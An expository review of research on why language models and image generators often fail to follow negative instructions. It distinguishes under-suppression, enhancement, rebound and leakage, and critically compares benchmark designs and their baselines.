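# Why negative instructions fail in generative models, and what research on human suppression suggests

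## What negative instructions ask for, and four ways they can fail

Users give text and image generators instructions in ordinary language, and often tell them what to leave out, as in "Name the capital of France without using the word Paris" or "a desk without a lamp". People have little trouble with either instruction, but a language model will often answer "Paris", and an image generator will often draw a desk with a lamp on it.

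A negative instruction names something to leave out or not do. Its target is the word, object, concept or behaviour it forbids. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) put 2,500 questions like the Paris one to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The model broke the ban in 44% of its answers to questions where, without the ban, it gave the target a probability of at least 80%. The desk example comes from *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, in which Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested six image generators on prompts of that kind.

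A negative instruction usually accompanies a task, so complying means leaving out what is forbidden and still completing the task. In the parlour game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess a word without saying any of the words on a forbidden list. A player who stayed silent would avoid every forbidden word but lose the game. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tests two open language models on an Italian version, partly because the game requires both avoiding the words and giving useful clues. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) likewise fails an image generated for "a non-wooden bench" if it contains no bench.

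### How a prompt becomes text or an image

A language model takes the text so far, which begins with the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get 44%, "the" 33%, and other words less. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

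The probabilities start out as logits, raw scores that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts them:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Exponentials are always positive, so a low logit makes a token unlikely but never impossible. A ban on "Paris" in the prompt adds a few tokens to the context, including "Paris" itself, rather than switching on a separate filter. Those tokens raise some logits and lower others.

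Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random visual noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network uses the prompt to estimate what noise to remove. The prompt is first turned into lists of numbers by a language network called a text encoder. "A desk without a lamp" can therefore go wrong because the encoder produces numbers too close to those for "a desk with a lamp", or because the denoising network fails to act on the difference.

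Many image programs also have a second text box, the negative prompt, where users list what they want left out of the image. It works through classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the difference between a model's predictions with and without a prompt. Typing "without a lamp" in the main box is a different operation from typing "lamp" in the negative box, and success with one doesn't show whether the other will work.

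### Understanding, complying and not representing

Three abilities get mixed up in talk of models that "don't understand no".

The first is understanding a negated statement. Negation reverses or excludes a meaning with words such as "not", "without" and "no". A system that understands "the desk has no lamp" treats that statement as false if the desk has a lamp.

Understanding a negation differs from complying with a ban, which requires suppression, the attempt to keep a target out of thought or output. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) distinguish the two in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. "Not dangerous" changes what would make a sentence true, while an instruction to avoid a concept is meant to keep it out of what the model generates. A system could succeed at one and fail at the other. Rana argues that Qwen understands the ban but fails to suppress the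 target, since the ban often lowers the target's probability even when the target still appears. This drop is fair evidence that the ban has an effect, but weaker evidence of comprehension, because a learned habit of lowering the probability of whatever follows "do not use the word" would produce the same drop.

A third ability is not representing the target at all, which is a much stranger thing to ask for. A model's hidden states are the numbers it computes between input and output, and researchers can test whether those numbers carry information about a concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives, as instructed, but still carries knife-related information internally. In their experiments, the target was generally easiest to recover from the hidden states when the model was asked for it, somewhat harder when the model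 was told to avoid it, and far harder when the prompt didn't mention it. This is unsurprising, because following a ban seems to require some record of what the ban covers. Someone who answers "the city on the Seine" to avoid saying "Paris", for example, is presumably thinking of Paris. So a target that persists inside the model does not show that the ban failed. Its persistence matters more if the worry is that a cleverly worded later prompt could draw the content out.

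Benchmark tests measure how often targets appear in the output despite the instruction, under controlled prompts. Reports from deployed products show that this also happens in real use, but seldom show how often. Measurements inside models show what a ban changes before any output appears. Training experiments show what a model learns from text that denies or forbids something. Human experiments show whether people fail in the same pattern, though that is not yet evidence of the same cause.

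### Three prompts to compare

Judging whether a ban worked requires comparing it with another prompt. There are two obvious choices for that prompt, which makes three conditions in all. The text examples here are from Ramnauth and Scassellati.

| Condition | What the prompt does | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not name the target | "Describe an arctic environment." | "a desk" |
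| Mentioned | Asks for the target | The same, plus "Include white bear in the description." | "a desk with a lamp" |
| Forbidden | Bans the target | The same, plus "Do not mention white bear." | "a desk without a lamp" |

The mentioned condition shows whether the generator can produce the target at all. A generator that cannot draw lamps will pass every test that tells it to leave them out. The absent condition shows whether the target would have appeared anyway. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that cups rarely fly, so a generator that ignores the word "not" will still do well on "a cup that is not flying".

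"Absent" means that the target is missing from the prompt, though it may still appear often in the output. Without a ban, a model asked for the capital of France will say "Paris" almost every time, so a ban can hardly make the word more frequent. Descriptions of the Arctic mention polar bears much less often without a ban, so a ban could increase those mentions considerably.

Studies often run only two of the three conditions. Rana compares the forbidden and absent conditions, while Gautam and colleagues compare the forbidden and mentioned conditions, so the two designs can detect different failures.

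### The four failures

The most straightforward failure is under-suppression, where the ban makes the target less likely but not by enough to keep it out. Rana found that in 40% of the prompts on which Qwen failed, the ban had cut the target's probability by more than 0.1, but the forbidden word was still the model's top choice. Gautam and colleagues call under-suppression the dominant failure in image generators. They also count cases where the ban made no visible difference, which is the extreme form of the same failure.

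Immediate enhancement means that the target is more frequent during suppression than in a stated comparison condition. The term comes from psychology, where researchers disagree about which comparison to use. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) compares people who try not to think of something with people who deliberately concentrate on it. This is the mentioned condition, and it makes enhancement hard to show, because people avoiding a white bear have to think of it more than people who are trying to think of it. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the comparison with a group that doesn't suppress. That group is not quite in an absent condition, because the experimenter names the white bear when asking everyone to signal whenever it comes to mind.

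Rebound means that the target appears more often after suppression ends than it would have without suppression. The best-known explanation is ironic process theory, which attributes it to a mental process that keeps checking for the unwanted thought. However, Niczyporuk concludes that the evidence for such paradoxical effects in people is insufficient.

For a language model, "after" needs a careful definition. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting changes only the context and the activations, not the model's weights. A ban in one conversation therefore cannot cause a rebound in a later one unless the program carries the text over. A test for rebound would ban the target, lift the ban later in the same conversation, and compare the result with a conversation that never contained a ban. Because the banned word would still be in the context, the test would also have to rule out the effect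 of simply naming it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, use "rebound" for something different. They instruct a model "do not mention X", follow this with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and then measure the probability of X. The ban is never lifted, so they are measuring immediate enhancement. They compare the result with the probability of X under a matched prompt with no ban, and with its average probability after the longest distractions. They treat that average as X's natural level, although X is still in the prompt.

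Leakage is the subtlest failure and the hardest to score. The target stays out, but related content appears in its place. A model told not to mention knives might write about cutting boards and chopping. But kitchens have cutting boards anyway, so measuring leakage also requires a comparison, and in Ramnauth and Scassellati's results the conclusion depends on which comparison is used. They scored how close each output came in meaning to the target. The average was 0.284 when the prompt banned the target and 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it, which suggests slight leakage. But the average was 0.299 when the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers, and compared with that, banning the target moved outputs away from it. The groups are also not fully comparable, because some outputs from the prompts that didn't mention the target or banned something unrelated name the target outright.

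Whether an answer counts as leakage also depends on what the person wanted. "The city on the Seine" is leakage if they wanted to keep Paris out of the conversation, but it fully complies if they only wanted to avoid the word "Paris".

### Priming as a possible cause

Priming occurs when naming the target makes it more likely. It is a possible cause of the four failures rather than a fifth one, and it often does no visible harm.

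Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, show the effect without any ban in the way. They put a short context in front of a factual question and measured what happened to the words in that context. In one example the context was the single random word "Promotion", and the question asked what colour mangoes are on the inside. "Promotion" became more probable as the answer. The same thing happened across all five language models they tested, with related sentences, irrelevant sentences and random words. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the effect on a single word w as a difference of logarithms, where c is the added context and q the question:

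log P(w given c and q) − log P(w given q alone)

A positive value means that adding the context raised the word's probability. Niu and colleagues found rises of 10 to 100 times, but the starting probabilities were typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A word that rises a hundredfold from 1 in 100,000 only reaches 1 in 1,000, so it will still almost never appear.

A ban names the target, which can prime it, and also suppresses it, but the output shows only the net effect. If the target's probability falls, priming may still have occurred but been weaker than the suppression. Rana treats a net rise in probability as the sign of priming. The probability rose in 27% of the prompts on which the model failed and in 13% of those on which it succeeded. So the model can still comply when a ban raises the target's probability, and most failures show no such rise.

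### One set of numbers, two verdicts

In a hypothetical test, a generator produces 1,000 outputs for each of three kinds of prompt. The target appears in 1% of outputs when the prompt doesn't mention it, 30% when the prompt asks for it, and 5% when the prompt forbids it.

Compared with the mentioned condition, the ban cut the number of outputs containing the target from 300 to 50. The failure to eliminate the remaining 50 is under-suppression. But the target appeared in only 10 outputs in the absent condition, where nobody mentioned it, so the ban also produced immediate enhancement, an increase over that baseline.

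The published measures differ in their baseline. Gautam and colleagues subtract the target's score under the ban from its score when the prompt asks for the target. Rana subtracts the target's probability under the ban from its probability when the prompt does not name the target. Both measures are designed so that a positive number means the ban helped. With the invented figures, Gautam and colleagues' measure gives +0.25 and Rana's gives −0.04.

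Both are correct, but they answer different questions, so "backfires" is meaningful only when the comparison is stated. Comparing with the mentioned condition shows whether a generator responds to the word "without" at all. Someone deciding whether to add "no lamp" to a prompt needs the comparison with the absent condition, and with these numbers would do better not to mention the lamp.

The answer for that second person depends heavily on how likely the target was before the ban. In Rana's data, when the target started with a probability of at least 80%, the ban clearly helped on average, despite its failures. When the target started below 20%, the ban had almost no effect on average, because its failures and successes nearly cancelled out. It raised the target's probability by an average of 0.41 on the 62 prompts where the model failed, and lowered it by an average of 0.02 on the 942 where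 the model succeeded.

Ramnauth and Scassellati ran all three conditions on the same material. Their outputs named the target 10.0% of the time in the absent condition, 48.3% in the mentioned condition and 0% in the forbidden condition. The zero appears to result from their excluding outputs that broke the ban from their analyses of the forbidden condition. Those analyses cover 375 outputs, compared with 408 in each of the other two conditions. If all 33 missing outputs named the target, the true rate was about 8%, which is two percentage points below the absent condition instead of ten.

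## Benchmark tests of language models

The first benchmarks in this area tested whether language models understand negated statements, and tests of whether models obey bans came later. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into fill-in-the-blank facts and gave both versions to five models, including BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. On most sets of questions, the models ranked the possible answers in nearly the same order with and without the "not".

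In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) reversed the instruction in each of nine datasets, so that "Generate the correct solution" became "Generate the incorrect solution". As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it improved on the original prompts but got worse on the reversed ones. OPT, a family of open models, also got worse on the reversed prompts as it grew. Researchers call this pattern, in which larger models do worse, inverse scaling.

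The average of the scores on the original and reversed prompts stayed at about 50% at every model size, which explains much of the pattern. A model that ignores the reversal gives its best correct answer to both prompts, so it loses on the reversed prompt whatever it gains on the original. The larger models probably scored lower on the reversed prompts because they were better at the original task, not because negation confused them more than it confused the small models.

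These prompts used words such as "incorrect" and "unnatural" and never "do not", so they were not bans. The form of a negation can affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found dramatically different accuracy on the same content depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the negation.

### Whether larger models still do worse

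*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found inverse scaling with negated verbs too. The smallest version of the GPT-neo model, with 125 million parameters, did best. Only instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, reduced the problem. This benefit is disputed because Jang and colleagues had also seen inverse scaling in instruction-tuned models.

Newer models mostly show the opposite trend. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 123 billion parameters, in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. The models had to say whether a statement followed from a short text. Each statement came in two versions, such as "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA", and the text supported exactly one of them.

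All nine models were less accurate on the negated versions, but the larger ones generally lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between size and robustness to negation was 0.867, where 1 would mean that every larger model was more robust than every smaller one. On Wikipedia texts, accuracy fell by 28.0% in the smallest model and 1.9% in the largest.

The benefit of size is less convincing with short image captions. The loss fell from 35.7% in the smallest model to 10.4% in the largest, but most of that improvement came in the step up from the smallest model. Llama lost 8.8% at 3 billion parameters and 8.0% at 70 billion, and Qwen lost 15.6% at 7 billion and 15.1% at 72 billion. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that the captions state fewer facts outright, so models rely on what is usually true.

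Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, report a similar trend on a harder test. They added a negation to ordinary questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which "Paris" is a good answer and "Madrid" a bad one. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer to the negated question.

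| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |

Larger Gemma models clearly did better than smaller ones. The largest Gemma outperformed both commercial models, though, so general ability alone doesn't explain the results. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

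These failure rates are high for an apparently trivial task, but the questions are odd. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, and a person asked that might assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". Some of the repeated answers may be guesses of that kind.

Inverse scaling is therefore not a general rule. It described models that mostly ignored negation, whereas newer models respond to it, though often too weakly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the open models it tested were nearly perfect on positive prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. Negation still shifted probability toward the correct answer, but often not by enough to change which answer was most likely.

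### Negation and false statements

Negation can also make a model's factual claims less reliable. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2 on four tasks involving negation: completing a prompt built on a false premise, generating facts under a constraint, answering multiple-choice questions, and generating facts freely. All three models hallucinated considerably on every task, presenting false statements as fact. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

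*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models detect hallucinations. The models wrongly flagged true statements significantly more often when the statements contained a negation. This happened in question answering, dialogue and summarisation.

Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that a model may answer a negated question wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge, rather than because of the negation. Counting only questions that the model could already answer, as Yoon and colleagues do, deals with this problem.

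### Opinions about what someone should not do

The results of *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) are easy to mistake for evidence that models disobey prohibitions. The study gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, either that he should rob the store or that he should not. The study counted disagreeing with "should not" as endorsing the robbery.

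By this measure, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". The second figure is less alarming when read with the first, because together they mean that the models disagreed with each proposal about three-quarters of the time. Those answers are incoherent, and a habit of answering "disagree" would explain them as well as a preference for the prohibited act would.

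The scoring also inflated the number of endorsements. Trained annotators read 198 responses and found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not genuine. In most of those cases, the model's explanation opposed the action that its answer endorsed.

Commercial models were steadier overall. Average endorsement went from 25% to 34% among the eight American models and from 37% to 21% among the four Chinese ones. Some dilemmas produced much larger changes, such as the robbery dilemma, where the American models went from 40% to 98%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed least across the different wordings, and a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering changed less than half as much as the version that doesn't. Larger models tended to be somewhat steadier, but not consistently.

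Elkins and Chun state that they measured opinions about what someone else should do. They leave open whether models that fail this test also disobey instructions.

### Bans on words, subjects and actions

A lexical ban forbids a word, a topical ban forbids a subject, and a behavioural ban forbids an action. Models often follow lexical bans well when they have room to write something else. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio and colleagues had models describe the target words on 194 Taboo cards, first with a prompt that didn't mention the forbidden words and then with one that banned them. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 avoided all the forbidden words in 34.0% of descriptions without the ban and 91.2% with it. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the figure rose from 24.7% to 72.2% when the model answered immediately, and reached 97.4% with the ban when it reasoned first.

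The rules also excluded words with the same root as a forbidden word, and the reasoning version's few violations were all of that kind. Scored the same way, 82.1% of people's spontaneous descriptions and 97.5% of their carefully written ones had no violations, though each figure is based on only about 40 descriptions. The models were much worse than people at giving useful clues. Human guessers got the word from 23% of the descriptions that models wrote under the ban, compared with 85% of the careful human ones.

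*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports similar compliance for two small models told to avoid a common word or punctuation mark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left out "the" in 99.2% of its responses, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 92.5%. Compliance was lowest, at 65.8%, when Llama was told to avoid colons, because it tends to write headings such as "Step 1:". However, the quality of the responses collapsed even when the models followed the instruction.

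The difficulty of a lexical ban seems to depend less on how common the word is than on whether there is another acceptable way to answer. This may explain the Qwen result, which is surprising at first because the same model so often failed to avoid words like "Paris", and "the" is far more common. A writer can nearly always rephrase a sentence to avoid "the", but Rana asked for exactly one English word, which leaves no good alternative to "Paris".

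Automatic scoring can also make compliance look worse than it is. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) told 15 models to write without a particular letter and classified the 5,267 failures. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, but 50 of those were refusals whose explanation contained the letter, and 8 were attempts at the task that broke the rule. Claude 4.7 Opus failed 146 times. In 72 cases it attempted the task and used the letter, in 46 it used the letter while restating the rule, and in 28 it refused. A refusal still leaves the user without the text they wanted, but it doesn't show that the model tried to avoid the letter and failed.

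Models do better with bans on topics. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models with user requests that conflicted with the system prompt, the instructions a developer sets before the conversation begins. The models kept to the developer's limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time on average, and obeyed bans on disparagement 96.4% of the time. One likely reason is that a model can often satisfy such a ban by declining the request, whereas declining would lose a game of Taboo.

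The worst results come from a robot test of behavioural bans. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), a control model trained only on positive instructions completed 229 of 250 trials with positive instructions and 31 of 250 with negated ones. It failed all 50 of the negated cooking trials. Because its training contained no negated instructions, this result isn't a good guide to chatbots, which are trained on many.

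Software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are closer to the usual case. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) scored bans and positive requirements separately over long conversations. As the conversations grew, agents became less likely to obey the bans but kept carrying out the required actions. The paper's preferred explanation is that an early ban competes with more and more later text for the model's attention. A model that follows a requirement also leaves examples in its own replies that it can later copy, while obeying a ban, such as one on bullet points, leaves no visible example.

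In these tests, behavioural bans failed most often and topical bans least often, while results for lexical bans ranged from almost perfect to poor. But the tests used different models and very different tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence about how the kinds of ban compare. The wide range among lexical bans suggests that the particular target matters more than the kind of ban.

### Whether bans fail more than positive instructions

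Bans may plausibly fail more often than positive instructions, but few studies have tested this fairly. A low score on bans alone doesn't show that bans are harder to follow, because models also fail many positive instructions. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with several requirements at once, models met only 37.5% of the individual requirements that a program could check, most of which were about format. Only two models, both versions of Gemini, met more than half. The models met 90.6% of looser requirements, such as keeping up a persona. The benchmark doesn't report bans separately, but it shows that scores vary widely with the type of requirement.

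A fair comparison of positive and negative instructions has to match their difficulty. Suppose a word appears in 90% of a model's answers without any instruction. Banning the word requires changing 90% of the answers, while requiring it means changing only 10%. The ban would fail more often even if the model handled "do" and "do not" equally well. A fairer comparison would pair the ban with a requirement to include a word that normally appears in 10% of answers.

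Bans in real use are rarely matched in this way, because people usually forbid things they expect to get. Rana's questions make this problem as severe as possible, since the forbidden word is the correct answer. The problem is milder in the comparison in *Omission Constraints Decay*, where a model has to override its default behaviour to obey a ban but only has to add something to meet a requirement.

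Some studies use matched items. Vrabcová and colleagues pair each statement with its negation and keep the text the same, and Yoon and colleagues do the same with questions. Both find that models do worse with negation, but neither tests bans. The robot study does, and it includes control trials that directly request either the permitted action or the forbidden one. The robot could usually do both, so the negated wording caused the difficulty, at least for a system that had never been trained on such wording.

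*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) provides the most useful test of language models because it changes only the wording of the instructions and keeps the required output the same. The instructions asked for an exact count of something, in positive and negative forms. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive version. A second wording with "avoid" did about as well as the positive version, so the word alone cannot explain the drop.

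A follow-up on nine models tested two rewordings of the positive instruction that kept it positive. A longer version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and a version that named the target later lowered it by 18.2 points. The "avoid" wording that had performed badly scored only 2.9 points below the version with the later target. Most of the apparent penalty for negative wording could therefore have come from sentence length and the target's position.

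## Benchmark tests of image generators

Two large benchmarks from autumn 2026 measured how well image generators follow negative instructions, and in both, the generators often drew what the prompt excluded. The larger, T2I-NSI, appeared in November and is the source of the desk-and-lamp example. Gautam and colleagues had a language model write nearly 760,000 pairs of prompts about 5,082 objects. In one pair, the positive prompt describes a rural road with an ambulance on it, and the negated prompt describes the road with no ambulance. A generator draws both, from the same random noise where the program allows it, so any difference between the pictures should come mostly from the negation.

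Three recognition programs then rate each picture from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the target. One is CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. Another answers questions about pictures, and the third locates objects in them. The picture's score is the median of the three ratings, and a generator's sensitivity is the average drop in that score from the positive prompt to the negated one.

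A generator would get 1 if it always drew the target on request and always left it out when told to, and about 0 if it ignored the negation. The table shows results for three open models, which anyone can download, followed by three commercial ones. The last three columns leave out 62% to 74% of pairs because the target scored too low under the positive prompt for the benchmark to classify the result.

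| Generator | Sensitivity | Target clear in both pictures | Target weakened by the negation | Target removed by the negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 0.03% |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 7.7% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
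| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

These poor results are partly due to the scoring. The question-answering program's ratings fell by 0.09 to 0.16 on average when the prompt contained a negation, while CLIP's and the object locator's hardly moved. Since the benchmark takes the middle rating, a change in one program's rating can move the score only within the range between the other two. A sensitivity of 0.038 therefore doesn't mean that 3.8% of negations worked.

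The score is more useful for comparing generators. The commercial models were first tested on prompts written by a different language model from the one used for the open models, so Gautam and colleagues ran those prompts through the open models as well. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times as high as the open models' average, and Midjourney did no better than the open models.

### What people saw in the pictures

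Nine annotators checked pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 against a positive description of the target, without knowing whether the prompt had negated it. In a representative sample, they found the target visible in 87.3% of the pictures from negated prompts, close to the automatic figure of 85.3%. The researchers chose the cutoff behind this match after inspecting the data, which makes the match less impressive.

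Annotators and programs agreed much less on the categories in the table. They put a pair in the same category only 42% of the time, which is barely better than chance given how common some categories are. The annotators saw more complete successes than the programs did (6.2% of pairs against 0.5%), but also far more pairs in which the target was plainly present both times (59.8%). The table's percentages therefore depend heavily on the cutoffs, but the finding that targets usually appear despite a negation does not.

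A generator could also get a negation backwards and draw the lamp only when told to leave it out. The programs found five such inversions in about 456,000 results from the open models. Few pairs could qualify, though, because the target has to score below 0.3 under the positive prompt, and only about 0.6% of pairs meet that condition. The human judgments are better evidence, and they include three inversions in 600 pairs. By a looser measure, the negation raised the target's score by more than 0.1 in 4% to 8% of pairs. Some of those increases are presumably noise, since drawing the same pair again typically changed its score by about 0.05.

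Negations in these tests tend to under-suppress the target, meaning that they have a weak effect in the intended direction or no effect, and seldom remove the target entirely. A weak effect and no effect look the same in any single picture, so only the averages show that the generators respond to negation at all.

Open models did best when the prompt negated with an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst when it used "no" or "not". An opposite gives the generator something to draw instead. It is also hardly a ban, so including opposites in the overall averages probably overstates how well the generators handle prompts like "a desk without a lamp".

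### Separating negation from complexity

Adding a ban to a prompt also makes it more complicated, which itself causes errors. In NegT2IBench, from October, Elfatairy and colleagues controlled for this by comparing prompts with the same number of requirements and objects. For example, "a red cup" is paired with "a non-red cup", and "the backpack is above the parking meter" with "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Each prompt contains one to four such statements, with at most two positive and two negated. Eleven open models and variants generated four pictures for each of the 4,800 prompts, or 211,200 in total.

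Nine of the eleven models did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. FLUX.2-klein-9B dropped the most, from 72.8% of pictures correct to 29.0%. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, which got 36% of the positive prompts right and 44% of the negated ones. A model that often fails to draw a red cup is marked correct when the prompt forbids one, so the higher score on negated prompts isn't evidence of skill.

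Accuracy also fell sharply when prompts were more complex. With two positive and two negated statements in a prompt, no model got more than 8.4% of its pictures right.

The programs that scored the pictures also recorded why each statement failed. Of the 280,067 failed statements, 41.5% were negations that the picture violated by showing what the prompt had forbidden. Another 25.9% were positive statements that the picture contradicted, and most of the rest involved missing or surplus objects. The benchmark has equal numbers of positive and negated statements, so these shares can be converted into rates. The generators drew the forbidden thing for about 49% of negated statements and contradicted about 31% of positive ones.

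Colours show the effect most clearly. Accuracy was 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" and 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat, because an image that scores almost equally for red and another colour passes the first prompt and fails the second. Even so, a generator that treated "non-red" exactly like "red" would pass at most 15% of the negated prompts, so the negation had some effect.

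Negating a colour may still have been worse than not mentioning it. Missing or extra objects spoiled at most 15% of the pictures for the positive colour prompts. If these errors were about as common with the negated prompts, the forbidden colour appeared in more than half of those pictures. The benchmark uses ten colours, and most objects are unlikely to appear in one particular colour that often by default. Naming the colour to exclude it therefore probably made it more common, which would be immediate enhancement compared with prompts that don't mention the colour. NegT2IBench has no such prompts, though Elfatairy and colleagues suggest adding them.

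Negation reduced accuracy much less in statements about position. Accuracy for "near" and "far from" was 45.8% without a negation and 43.2% with one. Accuracy for "in front of" and "behind" was slightly higher with a negation, but in more than half of those successes the scoring program failed to determine which object was in front, which counts as a pass.

### Newer generators

Neither benchmark covers the newest commercial models. NegT2IBench tested only open models, and the commercial models in T2I-NSI are at least a generation old. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced GPT-Image-2.6 on 4 November, but the newest GPT-Image model in T2I-NSI is GPT-Image-1.5.

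*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that includes Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream-4.5. Negation is one of the 27 skills it tests, in a "grammar" group where open models did particularly badly. But that group also covers pronouns and consistency, and the benchmark doesn't pair negated prompts with positive ones, so it provides little evidence about negation itself. Newer commercial models may well do better, since GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image already led open models.

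### Captions seldom mention what is missing

A common explanation for these failures is the training data. Generators and their text encoders learn from captioned pictures, and captions describe what a picture shows. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negation words in 0.70% of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. Many of these words had nothing to do with the contents of the picture, such as the "NOT" in a rib recipe's line "You will NOT fail with this technique".

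Captions that people write specially for research also rarely contain negations. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) found negations in 896 sentences, or about 0.6% of the descriptions, in Flickr30K, a set of about 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. When any description of a photograph contained a negation, usually only one of the five did.

CLIP's training gives it little reason to learn from the few examples of negation it sees, which might otherwise be enough. CLIP turns each caption and each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of matching captions and pictures closer together than those of mismatched ones. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". A model can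 therefore match most captions correctly using only "dog" and "grass" and ignoring "not".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP-type models handled negation poorly on NegBench, a set of 79,000 test items. The models had to pick the one correct description of a picture from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer was a positive sentence, but only 3% of the time when it was a negated one. Guessing would have given 25%. One explanation is that the wrong options included sentences that denied something visible, such as "This image does not include a dog" under a picture of a dog. A model that ignores "not" would rate that sentence a very good match. Models with seven times as many parameters did no better.

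Alhamoud and colleagues also tested the caption explanation by retraining CLIP on about 30 million captions with accurate negations added. Its accuracy on one multiple-choice test rose from 39.2% to 47.3%. Retraining on the original captions for the same pictures lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negations. This is good evidence that the lack of negated captions contributes to the problem, but it doesn't show that adding more would solve it, since the retrained model still got more than half the questions wrong.

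### Whether the encoder loses the negation

CLIP's failures are relevant to image generators because many of them use its text encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues compared vectors for 24 positive and 24 negated phrasings about each object. The two groups overlapped in CLIP but were clearly separated in a language model trained only on text.

The encoder explanation goes back at least to Hwang, Kim and colleagues' *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024). They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw an abstract idea without some unrelated object, such as despair without a cat, and found the object in 75.54% of the pictures. They then examined CLIP's vectors. If "not" worked like subtraction, the vector for "despair not cat" should resemble the one for "despair" minus the one for "cat". Its similarity to that difference was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while its similarity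 to the sum of the two was 0.79, so the encoder represented the prompt mostly as despair plus a cat.

Hwang and colleagues called this the "white bear phenomenon" and described it as a vulnerability that models share with people, which went beyond their evidence. They didn't test prompts that asked for despair without mentioning cats, so they couldn't show that banning cats increased their number, although it very likely did. They also based the comparison with people only on the similar outcome, and adding word vectors doesn't look much like a person's effort to suppress a thought.

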